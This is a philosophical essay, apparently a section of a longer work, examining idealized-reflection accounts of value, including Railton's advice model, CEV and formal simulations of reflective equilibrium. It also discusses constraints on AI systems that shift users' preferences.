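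The claim that attitudes based on a false belief about their object need correction is hard to dispute and is compatible with all the accounts. A stronger claim is that complete or vivid acquaintance also improves what people want for its own sake. This matters to the accounts of Firth, Sidgwick and Railton, and to CEV if knowing more includes knowing what experiences are like. Wide reflective equilibrium does not require it.

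Suppose Firth's observer, Railton's informed self and extrapolated humanity all opposed raising animals for food. They might agree because they had learned that pigs feel more than most people suppose, which would be an ordinary correction of fact. Or they might agree because picturing a slaughterhouse vividly enough turns almost anyone against it. In that case the same influence would have moved all three, and a defender of animal farming could ask whether it had informed their judgment or only changed their feelings.

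## The premise that the idealized person speaks for the actual one

Someone who acquired full information might judge better than before but change so much that her judgments did not determine what was good for the person she used to be. An account that defines a person's good by her idealized attitudes therefore also needs the premise that the idealized person speaks for the actual one. This premise is easy to overlook when philosophers call the idealized person "your informed self", which suggests that the two are the same person.

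### Identity, continuity and authority

Three relations might link an actual person to an idealized one:

- They may be the same person.
- They may be psychologically continuous, which means that a chain of overlapping memories, beliefs, aims and character traits connects them.
- The idealized person may have authority to advise the actual one, who then has reason to go by the idealized person's wishes even when her own are different.

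Personal identity, psychological continuity and authority can each hold without the others. After a severe brain injury, a man may remember nothing of his earlier life and no longer care about anything he used to. If having the same living body makes someone the same person, he is still the same person, though he has hardly any psychological continuity with his earlier self. A doctor can have authority to advise a patient without sharing any of the patient's memories. A man who has been drinking all evening is the same person who arrived at the party, and he remembers arriving, but he has no authority on whether he should drive home.

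Accounts of idealized reflection can also separate psychological continuity from identity. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe a parliament made up of simulated versions of one woman. Every member is psychologically continuous with her, but they cannot all be her, because she is only one person.

A full-information account requires the informed person's wishes to have authority for the actual person, and identity and continuity between the two matter only as possible grounds for that authority. Doctors have authority on other grounds, because they are better than patients at telling which drug will work. The informed person cannot have authority for that reason on a constitutive account, where her wishes make things good for the actual person, because there is no independent fact for her to get right. Enoch compares her to a watch whose reading determined the time. Her defender has to say that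 her wishes count because she is, in some sense, the person she is advising.

### The laborer who would have loved mathematics

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated laborer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving complicated theorems. The informed self would love to spend the day on a hard mathematical problem, but that has little to do with what would make the laborer's life good. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out the same mismatch in a trivial case. Someone going to a movie benefits from looking up the start time, but her informed self has no wish to because she already knows it.

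Railton's account, often called the advice model, avoids both problems by making the informed desire about the actual person's life. Someone's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The informed mathematician now considers what to want for a man without his education, rather than what he would enjoy himself. He may want that man to want a shorter working day or an evening class, rather than an afternoon with a theorem the man could not follow.

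But the informed self now needs a standard for turning his own preferences into advice, and Shemmer argues that the model does not supply one. John's wish that his neighbor would clean their common path more often shows what would suit John, not what is good for the neighbor. Likewise, if the informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the laborer, we would conclude that he had a perverse wish to see the laborer suffer. The model depends on the hope that people have some goodwill towards their counterparts, which identity or continuity may make likely but does not guarantee. One commenter on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88 imagines members of the parliament prolonging their debate to keep existing, or deciding that the original person is not really one of them and making her life as amusing as possible.

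Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make Railton's model circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at his well-being, which the model is supposed to explain. Shemmer instead requires the advice to be reasonable and to respect the actual person's autonomy, and then asks what the informed self could want under those conditions.

Suppose a woman who dislikes bitter lemonade is about to drink some, believing that it is gin. If her informed self merely wants her to stop wanting the drink, it wants a sudden change of mind that nothing she knows would explain. If the informed self imagines her as already knowing everything, the advice is meant for someone just like the informed self, and the laborer would again be advised to prove theorems. Shemmer settles on a stricter reading, in which the informed self may want her to have a desire only if she could rationally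 adopt it on learning that her informed self wanted this. She, or someone she has good reason to trust, must be able in principle to understand the justification.

The lemonade example passes this test because anyone can check what is in the glass, but another of Shemmer's examples does not. A man in the mood for an action movie goes to see the latest Bond film. The film is good, but while watching it he finds he wants something subtler, and he has a terrible time. He would have enjoyed a drama and would plainly have been better off seeing one. But no fact he could have checked beforehand counted against his choice, so on the strict reading his informed self could not reasonably have wanted him to want the drama.

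In a harder case, a man hates gay people. His informed self has spent two weeks stuck on an island with a gay man, has come to respect gay people, and wants to move to San Francisco. The actual man can only conclude that the isolation drove his informed self insane. Shemmer infers that we must give up either this analysis of well-being or our intuitions about such cases.

The test may be too strict for movies. People often follow a friend's recommendations because earlier ones turned out well, even though they can't check the experiences behind them. If the informed self had been right about the last twenty films, the man would have good evidence about this one. Shemmer would object that this relies on a standing desire for pleasure, which a desire-based account is supposed to explain. But the man needs only an ordinary wish to be glad afterwards that he took the advice. A good record helps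 much less on the island, because the man who hates gay people would regard his later gladness as a symptom of the change.

### Rosati on authority

Rosati starts from the demand that what is good for someone must be able to matter to her. Shemmer does without this demand, which resembles the motivational intuition that Loeb finds behind these theories. If a woman learns that she would want something for herself under ideal conditions, that fact should matter to her somewhat, even if the thing itself still doesn't appeal to her. Rosati objects that it might not matter to her at all, because she could reply that the informed person is "not really her".

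Norlin illustrates the objection with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathize with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

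Murphy compares this with a familiar complaint about Rawls's original position, that agreements between imaginary people do not bind real ones. The comparison holds for agreements, because a promise someone would have made is not a promise. But a hypothetical opinion can be good evidence without binding anyone. A patient who learned that every well-informed doctor would advise against an operation would have reason to refuse it. This reply requires an independent fact for the opinion to be evidence of. A defender of CEV can therefore use it if they treat extrapolation as a way of estimating what is good for people, but a theorist who says that the informed opinion makes things good cannot.

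Rosati herself qualifies the objection. She allows that the informed standpoint can have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that led someone to seek it, even if the informed person is not the same person in the ordinary sense. A woman who does not want to choose between the convent and the trading floor in ignorance has a reason to listen to someone who knows both. But Rosati still worries that becoming fully informed would change someone's personality so much that she could not rule out having acquired traits she would have good reason to find repugnant.

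Beaulieu replies to a related objection, that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu would count the ideals among the motives. This helps if the tactless friend wishes she were more sensitive, because she then already aspires to the advisor's empathy. If she has no such wish, the advisor is still a stranger with different concerns.

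Norlin treats whether real people would care what their advisors wanted as an empirical question. He also notes that Rosati speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Few people would disown the self they would be in those conditions. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based accounts is that the standards for judging someone's life must not be "completely alien" to her own ends. Modest idealization easily respects this intuition, but the risk of violating it grows as an account requires more information.

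### An advisor who thinks she would be better off dead

Sobel raised a different problem for the advice model, which Muehlhauser and crazy88 also discuss. An ideal self who has known perfection might conclude that her limited counterpart would be better off dead. Sobel does not deny that death may sometimes be best for someone, but he worries that the ideal self would reach this conclusion by comparing the two lives instead of asking how good the limited one is. People may make the same mistake when they imagine surviving an accident with severe mental damage. They see how much they would lose and can overlook whatever would still be good in their lives.

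One commenter replied that an ideal self who thought so little of the actual person's life would recommend raising that person to the ideal level, not killing her. The commenter argued that this must be possible, since whoever created the ideal self has already done it once. But nobody creates an ideal self on Railton's account, which concerns only what she would want if she existed. The advice would also turn the laborer into the mathematician, when the repair was supposed to keep their interests separate.

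Yudkowsky traces the harsh verdict to people's habit of judging gains and losses from their current position. He already wanted extrapolation to correct this habit because it produces circular preferences. With that correction, the ideal self would no longer experience the laborer's life as a huge loss. If she also had an accurate model of the laborer's responses, she would know that a modest improvement would be a large and joyful gain for him. This is a good reply, but it depends on making the correction before asking for her advice. Muehlhauser and crazy88 are less confident that the parliament would help. One reason to share their doubt is that if every member has known a vastly better life, they may all have the same bias, which a vote would not remove.

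### Galaxy Joe

The laborer could at least have come to understand the mathematician's values. A fully informed mind might have to be far larger than any human's, and its values might not be intelligible at all. In one thought experiment, a man named Joe meets "galaxy Joe", the being he would become with full information, whose brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces among microscopic mirrored machines, carrying out a computation that Joe lacks the concepts to describe. Galaxy Joe explains that the computation is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

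Whether Joe and galaxy Joe are the same person hardly matters here. Joe has no idea whether to trust galaxy Joe, even though the two are psychologically continuous by hypothesis. This is a problem even for a defender of idealization who denies that they are the same person and bases galaxy Joe's authority on continuity instead.

We should sometimes listen to an advisor we don't understand. A four-year-old cannot see why her parents would spend an evening talking, though she may love doing it herself one day. Yet no one deciding whether to put down an old dog would consult the being that the dog would become if its brain grew to the size of a galaxy. If people differ from dogs in this respect, it may be because they wonder what they should value and often want to know what they would think if they understood more. Their own wishes would then give the informed self some authority. But people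 who want to understand more usually want something like a wise friend's view, and it is doubtful that their wish extends to galaxy Joe.

A defender could also imagine a series of intermediate Joes, each of whom understands the next and approves of the change. Suppose each step replaces a random tenth of the values Joe has at that point. After 20 steps he keeps 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of his original values, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. Each Joe is strongly connected to the next, so the last is psychologically continuous with the first, even though they share almost none of their values. This kind of continuity is too weak to give the last Joe authority over the first.

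### Preferences that change with the life chosen

A person's values can also shift without any superhuman learning, because of the life she leads. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a philosopher who can teach in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. An unmarried person has the opposite problem. If she marries, she will adopt standards that her marriage does not meet and prefer being single, and if she stays single, she will prefer being married.

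These possible selves may still disagree even when all of them are more fully informed. Even if someone has the facts and reasons well about means, her desires still depend on her character, and the choice affects her character. Bykvist considers the reply that each self should also know how her attitudes would change. A bachelor who learned that he would not favor marriage once he was married might see no point in marrying. But this reply works only for desires that are conditional on their own persistence, and personal ideals usually are not. Someone who wants to be honest ten years from now wants this even if he will have stopped caring about honesty by then. A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal desires as desires for whatever is objectively desirable, but then the desires would not help explain a person's good.

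Agreement between the possible selves is not always enough either. In a case adapted from another of Bykvist's, a woman can stay in her village or move to a city. Positive numbers mean she favors a life, negative numbers that she disfavors it, and zero that she is indifferent.

| Life she leads | Attitude to village life | Attitude to city life |
|---|---|---|
| Village | 0 | −2 |
| City | 8 | 6 |

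She prefers the village whichever life she leads, so the village life seems better for her. But she will be indifferent to her life if she stays there, and she will favor her life if she moves to the city. If a life is good for someone exactly when she favors it while leading it, the city life is good for her and the village life is not, so the village life cannot be the better one. The two principles therefore contradict each other. Bykvist rejects the first because he judges each life by her attitude to it while she is leading it. On his view, both of her possible selves could be fully informed and advise her to stay in the village, and both would be wrong about which life was better for her.

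Letting a person's actual preferences decide does not solve the problem either. If "actual" refers to whichever life comes about, a philosopher's life is best for someone only if he becomes a philosopher. He would have to know what he was going to choose before he could work out what to choose.

### Judging a change by how it ends

The same difficulty arises for AI systems that influence what their users want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose several constraints on such systems, including one they call reflective endorsement. Let τ be the whole course of events, including changes in the person's preferences, and let θ_T be her preferences at the end. The constraint is

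D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied she is at the end with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high if, by her final preferences, she would rather have had some readily available alternative.

This constraint protects people from changes they will regret, but not from changes that also stop them from feeling regret. The altruist who becomes an egoist by reading a novel will be glad she read it, and galaxy Joe does not object to how he came to exist. Both choices satisfy the constraint in the career example, and neither does in the marriage example if ε is small. When the village woman's two possible lives are treated as alternatives to each other, the constraint favors the village, which is the opposite of Bykvist's verdict.

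Kanwal and Tran do not rely on endorsement alone. They also limit how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline at time t, they require

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t.

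They describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as defined it limits the size of the gap. A system that moved her preferences by 0.01 a day, always in the same direction, would exceed a limit of 0.05 on the sixth day.

A tight enough limit on how far a person can change would keep anyone from becoming galaxy Joe, but the size of a change doesn't show whether it is good. The laborer who comes to love mathematics may change as much as the altruist who becomes an egoist. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They present their constraints as one possible set and say that designers must make further value judgments about which changes are improvements.

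### Which accounts need the premise

Firth's analysis does not need this premise, so the claim that all four accounts share it is false. His ideal observer is nobody in particular, so she does not have to be identical to or continuous with anyone, and she advises no one. On his analysis, a moral claim could be true even if the speaker saw no reason to care how the observer would react. Her otherwise normal human nature links her to human beings in general, not to any individual. If the laborer protested that the observer was not really him, Firth could agree without giving up his analysis.

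Among full-information accounts, Railton's most clearly depends on the premise, since it consists entirely of what the idealized self wants for the actual one. Brandt's depends on it much less, because a person who completes his therapy has learned nothing beyond the science of her day and may differ from her earlier self only in having lost some aversions, such as a fear of dogs.

Reflective equilibrium links the idealized person to the actual one through the judgments she starts with. She makes each revision herself, for reasons she accepts at the time, so there is no separate advisor. She needs to assume that revisions made this way keep their authority however far they lead. This assumption is weaker than Railton's, but the wide form needs it, since Rawls allows her sense of justice to change radically and many small revisions can add up, as they did for Joe. Nobody is likely to complete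 the process, so the finished equilibrium belongs to a hypothetical person, and the complaint about imaginary contracts applies to it too.

CEV needs this link to hold for a whole population. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think that extrapolating humanity might require extrapolating individuals at least in part, in which case the objections to ideal advisors may also apply to CEV. The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" strengthens the link, because it gives weight to each person's own ideals. The clause about growing up together may weaken it, because other people then help to determine what each person becomes. If the aim is only to estimate what is good for people, CEV can tolerate some individuals whose extrapolated selves no longer speak for them. A drift that affected everyone in the same way would be more dangerous, because the AI is supposed to act where extrapolated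 wishes cohere, and a common drift would make them cohere. Christiano's formalization has a narrower problem. It models one person, so everyone else would need another reason to accept that person's conclusions.

Railton's account and CEV could both fail if learning enough changed people so much that they could no longer speak for their former selves. That failure could not explain why Firth's observer gave the same verdict. But she and Railton's informed self both need vivid information, which might still have moved them in the same direction.

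## The premise that reflection reaches a definite result

Even if an idealized person can speak for the actual one, her reflection settles nothing unless it arrives at an answer. If she went on changing her mind about farming animals forever, she would have no final view for an account to report. Philosophers often write about "the" attitudes someone would have after ideal reflection, as though there were exactly one set of them. This assumption combines four claims:

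- Reflection stops, because the person reaches attitudes that she has no further reason to revise.
- Her starting point and her standards pick out a single best end state.
- She reaches the same end state by any route, for example whichever arguments she meets first.
- Different people reach the same end state.

Even if reflection that improves a person's views at every step must eventually stop, it may have several possible stopping points. One of them may be the best, but the person may still end up at another. People who start with different views may never agree, even if each of them would reach the same result every time.

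The accounts depend on different parts of this premise. Firth's analysis and CEV both require agreement, but Firth's describes no process, so it needs no assumptions about stopping points or routes. A full-information account of one person's good requires only that the person's own reflection give a single result. Reflective equilibrium is the best account for testing these claims because it is the only one of the four that researchers have turned into a working computer model.

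### A formal model

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) represents a topic as a finite list of sentences and their negations, together with a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She may not accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can contain contradictions that only an argument would reveal. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences, called principles, and its content is everything that follows from them.

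She has three aims. Account is the fit between her commitments and the content of her theory. Systematicity is the theory's ability to imply a lot from few principles. Faithfulness is the extent to which she keeps the commitments she began with. Each aim has a score of 1 − x², where x measures how far she falls short:

- For account, x = (m + 0.3k)/N, where m is the number of commitments that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, k is the number of sentences it implies on which she has no view, and N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.
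- For systematicity, x is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- For faithfulness, x is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by N.

Squaring x makes a small shortfall cheap and a large one expensive. The overall score is a weighted sum,

Z = α₁ · account + α₂ · systematicity + α₃ · faithfulness,

with weights that add up to 1. The process then runs as follows:

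1. The person starts with her initial commitments.
2. She keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest Z.
3. She keeps this theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest Z.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until neither changes anything. She has then reached a fixed point.

If several options tie for the highest score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random.

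Beisbart and colleagues prove that this process always stops. Every change she makes raises Z, so she can never return to a state she has left, and there are only finitely many states. The proof only holds if the list of sentences and arguments stays the same. The process isn't guaranteed to stop for someone who keeps discovering new arguments, and the reflection that Rawls and Yudkowsky had in mind presumably includes such discoveries.

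### One adjustment by hand

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example with four sentences, which come from a well-known philosophical debate about killing one person to save five:

- *Judge*: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
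- *Bridge*: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
- *Ban*: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else.

*Ban* implies *Judge* and *Bridge* and contradicts *Switch*. Suppose a woman starts by accepting *Judge*, *Switch* and *Bridge* and has no view on *Ban*. She gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10.

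She first looks for a theory. If she takes *Ban* as her only principle, it contradicts one of her commitments and implies one sentence on which she has no view, *Ban* itself. So x for account is (1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.325, and the account score is 0.894. Systematicity is 1 because there is only one principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she has not yet given anything up. She could instead use her three judgments as principles. They imply one another trivially and also imply that *Ban* is false, so account rises to 0.994, but with three principles and four sentences in the content, systematicity falls to 0.75.

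| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ban* | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| *Judge*, *Switch*, *Bridge* | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |

No other theory scores higher than *Ban*, so she adopts it and then reconsiders her commitments. Keeping the original three would leave Z at 0.942. If she instead accepts everything *Ban* implies, account rises to 1, while faithfulness drops only to 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375 because she has reversed one of her judgments. This raises Z to 0.994, the highest value she can reach. She now thinks the bystander is not permitted to divert the trolley, and further rounds change nothing.

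Now suppose she starts from the same judgments but with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so that she cares more about fit and less about having a simple theory. Her three judgments, treated as a theory, now score 0.946, while *Ban* scores 0.926. She keeps the judgments, adds the denial of *Ban*, and stops with a Z of 0.95, still believing that the bystander may divert the trolley.

The same woman, with the same arguments, has reached opposite verdicts because the weights differ. Under the new weights, accepting *Ban* and everything it implies would still score 0.994, above the 0.95 at which she stopped. She cannot reach that higher score because she revises her theory and her commitments in turn, and either change alone would lower her score.

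### How often the model gives one answer

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random sets of initial commitments on a topic with seven sentences. In 95% of cases, the fixed point had the highest possible Z. Of these, 75% were also what they call full equilibria, in which the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. So on small problems the process usually finds a best state, although the trolley example shows how it can fail.

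There may also be more than one best state. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' cases, a person's five initial judgments fit two incompatible principles equally well, so there are two best end states, and a random choice determines which one she reaches. When they reversed one of the five judgments, only one best state remained.

Freivogel tested uniqueness on a much larger scale, in response to critics such as Kelly and McGrath, who think reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify anything if careful people can use it and reach different views. The study used 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments. For each topic, Freivogel drew two random sets of initial commitments to represent two people thinking about the same question. The weights were 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 throughout.

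Of the 26,000 people, 13,621 could reach at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these (77%) could reach only one. The other 3,181 could reach different equilibria from the same starting point, depending on how they broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, both people could reach exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (about 27%) it was the same one for both.

Freivogel also looked for weaker forms of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if a person could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the pairs that started out incompatible, 27% became compatible, while 17% of those that started out compatible became incompatible. The average similarity between two people's commitments, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

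Some of the increase in compatibility has little to do with people coming to agree. The initial commitments could be inconsistent, and an inconsistent set is incompatible with every other set. A person who resolves her own contradictions can therefore become compatible with someone else without moving towards their views. The increase in similarity is better evidence of convergence, but it is modest.

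In a further test, Freivogel took 30 topics and started the process from every possible set of initial commitments, 2,186 for each topic. In the median topic, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria, so the method eliminates most combinations of views. Yet in all 30 topics, every sentence belonged to at least one equilibrium and its negation belonged to another. This matters more than the number of combinations to someone with a single question, such as whether people may raise animals for food, because the method never ruled out either answer. Freivogel does not see this as a problem, since people who learned that they had reached opposite conclusions could take the disagreement into account and revise further. That seems reasonable, but the model does not include such exchanges, so it gives no evidence about how they would end.

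### Whether shared weights produce the agreement

Both people in each of Freivogel's pairs had the same weights and accepted the same arguments. If those settings cause them to agree, some of their agreement reflects a shared taste in theories rather than anything about the question. Freivogel repeated the simulations with four other sets of weights, given here in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

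| Weights | One person has a unique result | Two people have the same result | Compatible pairs, start and end | Different equilibria per topic (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% | 33 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% | 32 |

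Sharing weights is not enough for agreement, since most pairs in every row still reached different results. But the rate of agreement depends on which weights they share. Two people who both cared a lot about systematicity reached the same result more than twice as often as two who cared little about it and a lot about keeping their initial views.

Freivogel attributes the increase in agreement to systematicity, which leaves fewer candidate theories. The table only partly supports this. In the three rows where faithfulness has a weight of 0.10, raising systematicity from 0.20 to 0.35 and then to 0.55 reduces the number of equilibria from 32 to 22 to 16, as the explanation predicts. But the share of pairs with the same result falls from 31% to 27% before rising to 34%. Low faithfulness probably also contributes, because people who give up their starting points more readily keep fewer of their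 differences. The rows are also only roughly comparable, since each includes only people who reached a full equilibrium, and in some rows these people were more compatible to begin with.

The model's measure of systematicity is a shared setting. Any theory with one principle gets the maximum score of 1, even if that principle implies nothing beyond itself. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, point out this defect and consider several replacements, none of which meets all of their criteria. If two people both overrate single-principle theories, they may agree partly because of this shared error in their standards, as in common-mode software failures.

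None of these simulations measures the effect directly, because none compares pairs who share weights with otherwise similar pairs who do not. The trolley example shows only that a difference in weights can be enough to produce disagreement.

Freivogel and Cacean did vary the weights systematically, using 36 combinations with each of four versions of the model. Two versions replace the score 1 − x² with 1 − x, so that each additional bit of shortfall lowers the score by the same amount. Two versions let the person change her mind about only one sentence at a time, as real people tend to, instead of considering every possible theory or set of commitments. With 200 random topics and 20 starting points for each, this came to 576,000 set-ups.

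When the person could consider every option, she usually stopped at a best state. When she could change only one sentence at a time, she did so less often, and less often still as the number of sentences grew. In all four versions, she never reached many of the best states. The results depended so heavily on the weights and the size of the topic that Freivogel and Cacean declined to draw general conclusions about which version is best.

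They also proved that, in the versions that use 1 − x, if account has more weight than faithfulness, the theory implies exactly the person's commitments in every best state. If faithfulness has more weight, she keeps all her initial commitments in every best state, however poorly they fit her theory. A tiny change in the weights can therefore determine whether she revises her judgments until they fit or never gives any of them up. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In these versions, whether they are right depends on which weight is larger, and nobody has shown that reason requires either one to be.

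### Meeting the cases one at a time

The people in Beisbart and colleagues' model can see all the sentences from the beginning, so only ties can make their route affect the result. Real people meet cases in some order, and a puzzling early case can shape how they handle later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modeled this kind of reflection in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*.

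In their model, a case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which another case may differ and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with her principle, she can move the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case.

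Suppose there are four features, her central case is YYYN, and her tolerance is one feature in four. She meets NYYY and has the intuition that her principle should cover it, but it differs from YYYN in two features. She could move the central case to NYYN or to YYYY, which are equally small changes. If she later meets NNYN and has no intuition about it, she will accept it if she moved to NYYN and reject it if she moved to YYYY, so her verdict on NNYN depends on an arbitrary choice she made to accommodate NYYY.

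Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who reflected separately on 32 cases with five features each. They designed the process so that everyone was certain to reach an equilibrium. There are 128 possible principles, excluding trivial ones that cover everything or nothing. If all 128 were equally likely, two people would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the same one by luck.

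When the ten people started with different principles, they ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. Starting with the same principle reduced that number, but they still diverged, especially when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle gave them another chance to change course. Agreeing on which features mattered most made only a small difference. To reliably reach only a few equilibria, they had to share a starting principle, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of features and a number of intuitions, and also consider the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would have so much in common.

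They also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that people never had an intuition to accept a case unless it had a certain feature. This noticeably helped people reach the same principle only when about a tenth of the cases or fewer came with an intuition. One might have expected the pattern to guide everyone towards the same principle even when intuitions were more common, much as a moral truth might if people's intuitions tracked it.

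Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that their simplifications favor the method, so real people should find it even harder to converge. This is convincing about whether each person reaches an equilibrium, which the simplifications guarantee, but less convincing about whether people agree with each other. In the model, nobody reconsiders a case after accepting or rejecting it, so the effects of the order in which cases come up are permanent. People who could go back to earlier cases might undo some of those effects. The model also counts two equilibria as different whether they differ on one case or on nearly all of them, and people with slightly different principles could still give the same answer to most questions. The results are therefore strong evidence that the path of reflection affects its result, but weaker evidence of deep disagreement.

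Neither this model nor Freivogel's includes conversation between people. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities reach a shared equilibrium, interaction accounts for much of it. If they are right, CEV's clause about growing up together would make convergence more likely than separate reflection would. But agreement among people who have influenced one another is weaker evidence for what they agree on than agreement they reached independently.

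### Who chooses the procedure

In all these models, the researchers chose the rules of reflection. Anyone who uses idealized attitudes as a standard has to make a similar choice, and different procedures can lead the same person to different values, as with the novel that would turn an altruist into an egoist. On a constitutive account, there is no independent truth about value against which to compare the procedures. There seem to be three ways to justify the choice.

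A theorist could defend a procedure without referring to the person's attitudes at all. The natural candidate is a procedure that gives her full information, because she then has no facts left to learn, and whatever remains undecided is up to her. But most people's wants conflict, and defenders of idealization expect the procedure to make those wants more coherent. Full information does not determine how to do this, since her final values may still depend on the order in which she learns the facts or on how the procedure expands her mind to hold them.

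The theorist could instead appeal to her actual attitudes and use the kind of reflection she already trusts, which may mean hearing both sides, thinking when she is calm and avoiding people who flatter her. She could not then dismiss the result as the product of someone else's standards. But her attitudes about reflection are as likely to be confused or mistaken as her other attitudes. A man who trusts his guru completely would have the guru idealize his values. Idealization was meant to correct actual attitudes because they can lead people astray, but here uncorrected attitudes would control the correction. Her attitudes may also not cover the hard cases, since few people have a settled view about how to enlarge a brain.

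The remaining option is to use the procedure she would endorse after ideal reflection. CEV includes something like this, since it requires the extrapolation to proceed as people would wish. This is circular, because the theorist needs a procedure to find out which procedure she would endorse. One could respond by looking for a procedure that supports itself. If P(a) stands for the attitudes that procedure P produces from her actual attitudes a, then P supports itself when someone with the attitudes P(a) would approve of using P on a.

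The novel shows why this is not enough. If the altruist reads it, she will be glad she did and will approve of a procedure that includes it. If she does not, she will remain an altruist and approve of a procedure that leaves it out. She would approve of either procedure after following it, but the two lead to opposite values. In other cases there may be no procedure she would approve of, for example if every way of reflecting left her wishing she had reflected differently.

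One response is to accept that there are many ideal selves and let the actual person choose among them. Consider a woman who wants friends, good health, interesting work and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information, she might become a marine biologist, a banker who invests in clean energy, or a saboteur who blows up power stations. Each of these ideal selves develops from values she has now, but the biologist would be horrified by the saboteur, and the saboteur would despise the banker. She has no neutral self to compare their advice, and she can occupy only her present point of view. On this proposal, she may therefore give authority to whichever ideal self she chooses, so she decides who to be when she decides what to do.

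This describes fairly well how people make some large decisions. Someone who asks what her most courageous friend would do has already chosen a kind of adviser. The obvious objection is that the proposal gives the final say to the uninformed self, whose limitations were the reason to idealize. Perhaps she could answer that her choice is no more arbitrary than a theorist's choice on her behalf, and at least it is hers. But the proposal gives up the idea of a definite result that she could get wrong, because if she can tell in advance which of her ideal selves would eat meat, she can choose whichever one gives the verdict she wants.

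Christiano's construction suggests instead giving the person enough time for her views to converge. She would not have to stop at an arbitrary date, which answers the worry that someone might cut her deliberation short, and she could compare ways of reflecting before relying on one. This approach doesn't answer the worries about uniqueness and routes, since the woman in the trolley example also continued until nothing changed, and the weights had determined where she would stop. The person also couldn't easily tell whether she had finished. Her views might stay the same for a thousand years and then change when she thought of a new argument, or they might stay the same because she had lost the ability to take objections seriously.

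Designers of AI systems could also do without the assumption that reflection has a coherent end point. A system could help people notice mistakes and keep their options open as their values develop, without trying to compute where those values will end up. This would not require people's reflection to stop, or to stop in the same place. The system would still need some standard for telling better changes from worse ones, so its designers would face a smaller version of the choice between procedures.

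## What agreement between models with common assumptions confirms

The accounts of idealized reflection share some premises and differ on others, so any agreement between them would be agreement between partly overlapping theories. Scientists get this kind of agreement when several simplified models of the same thing give the same result. Philosophers of science call the search for such results robustness analysis and have argued about its value for decades.

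### Simplifications and a common assumption

The argument began with Levins (1966), who explained in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* why biologists cannot write down a complete model. A faithful account of several species evolving in a changing environment might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and any solutions would mean nothing to a reader. Biologists therefore simplify, but then they may not be able to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications.

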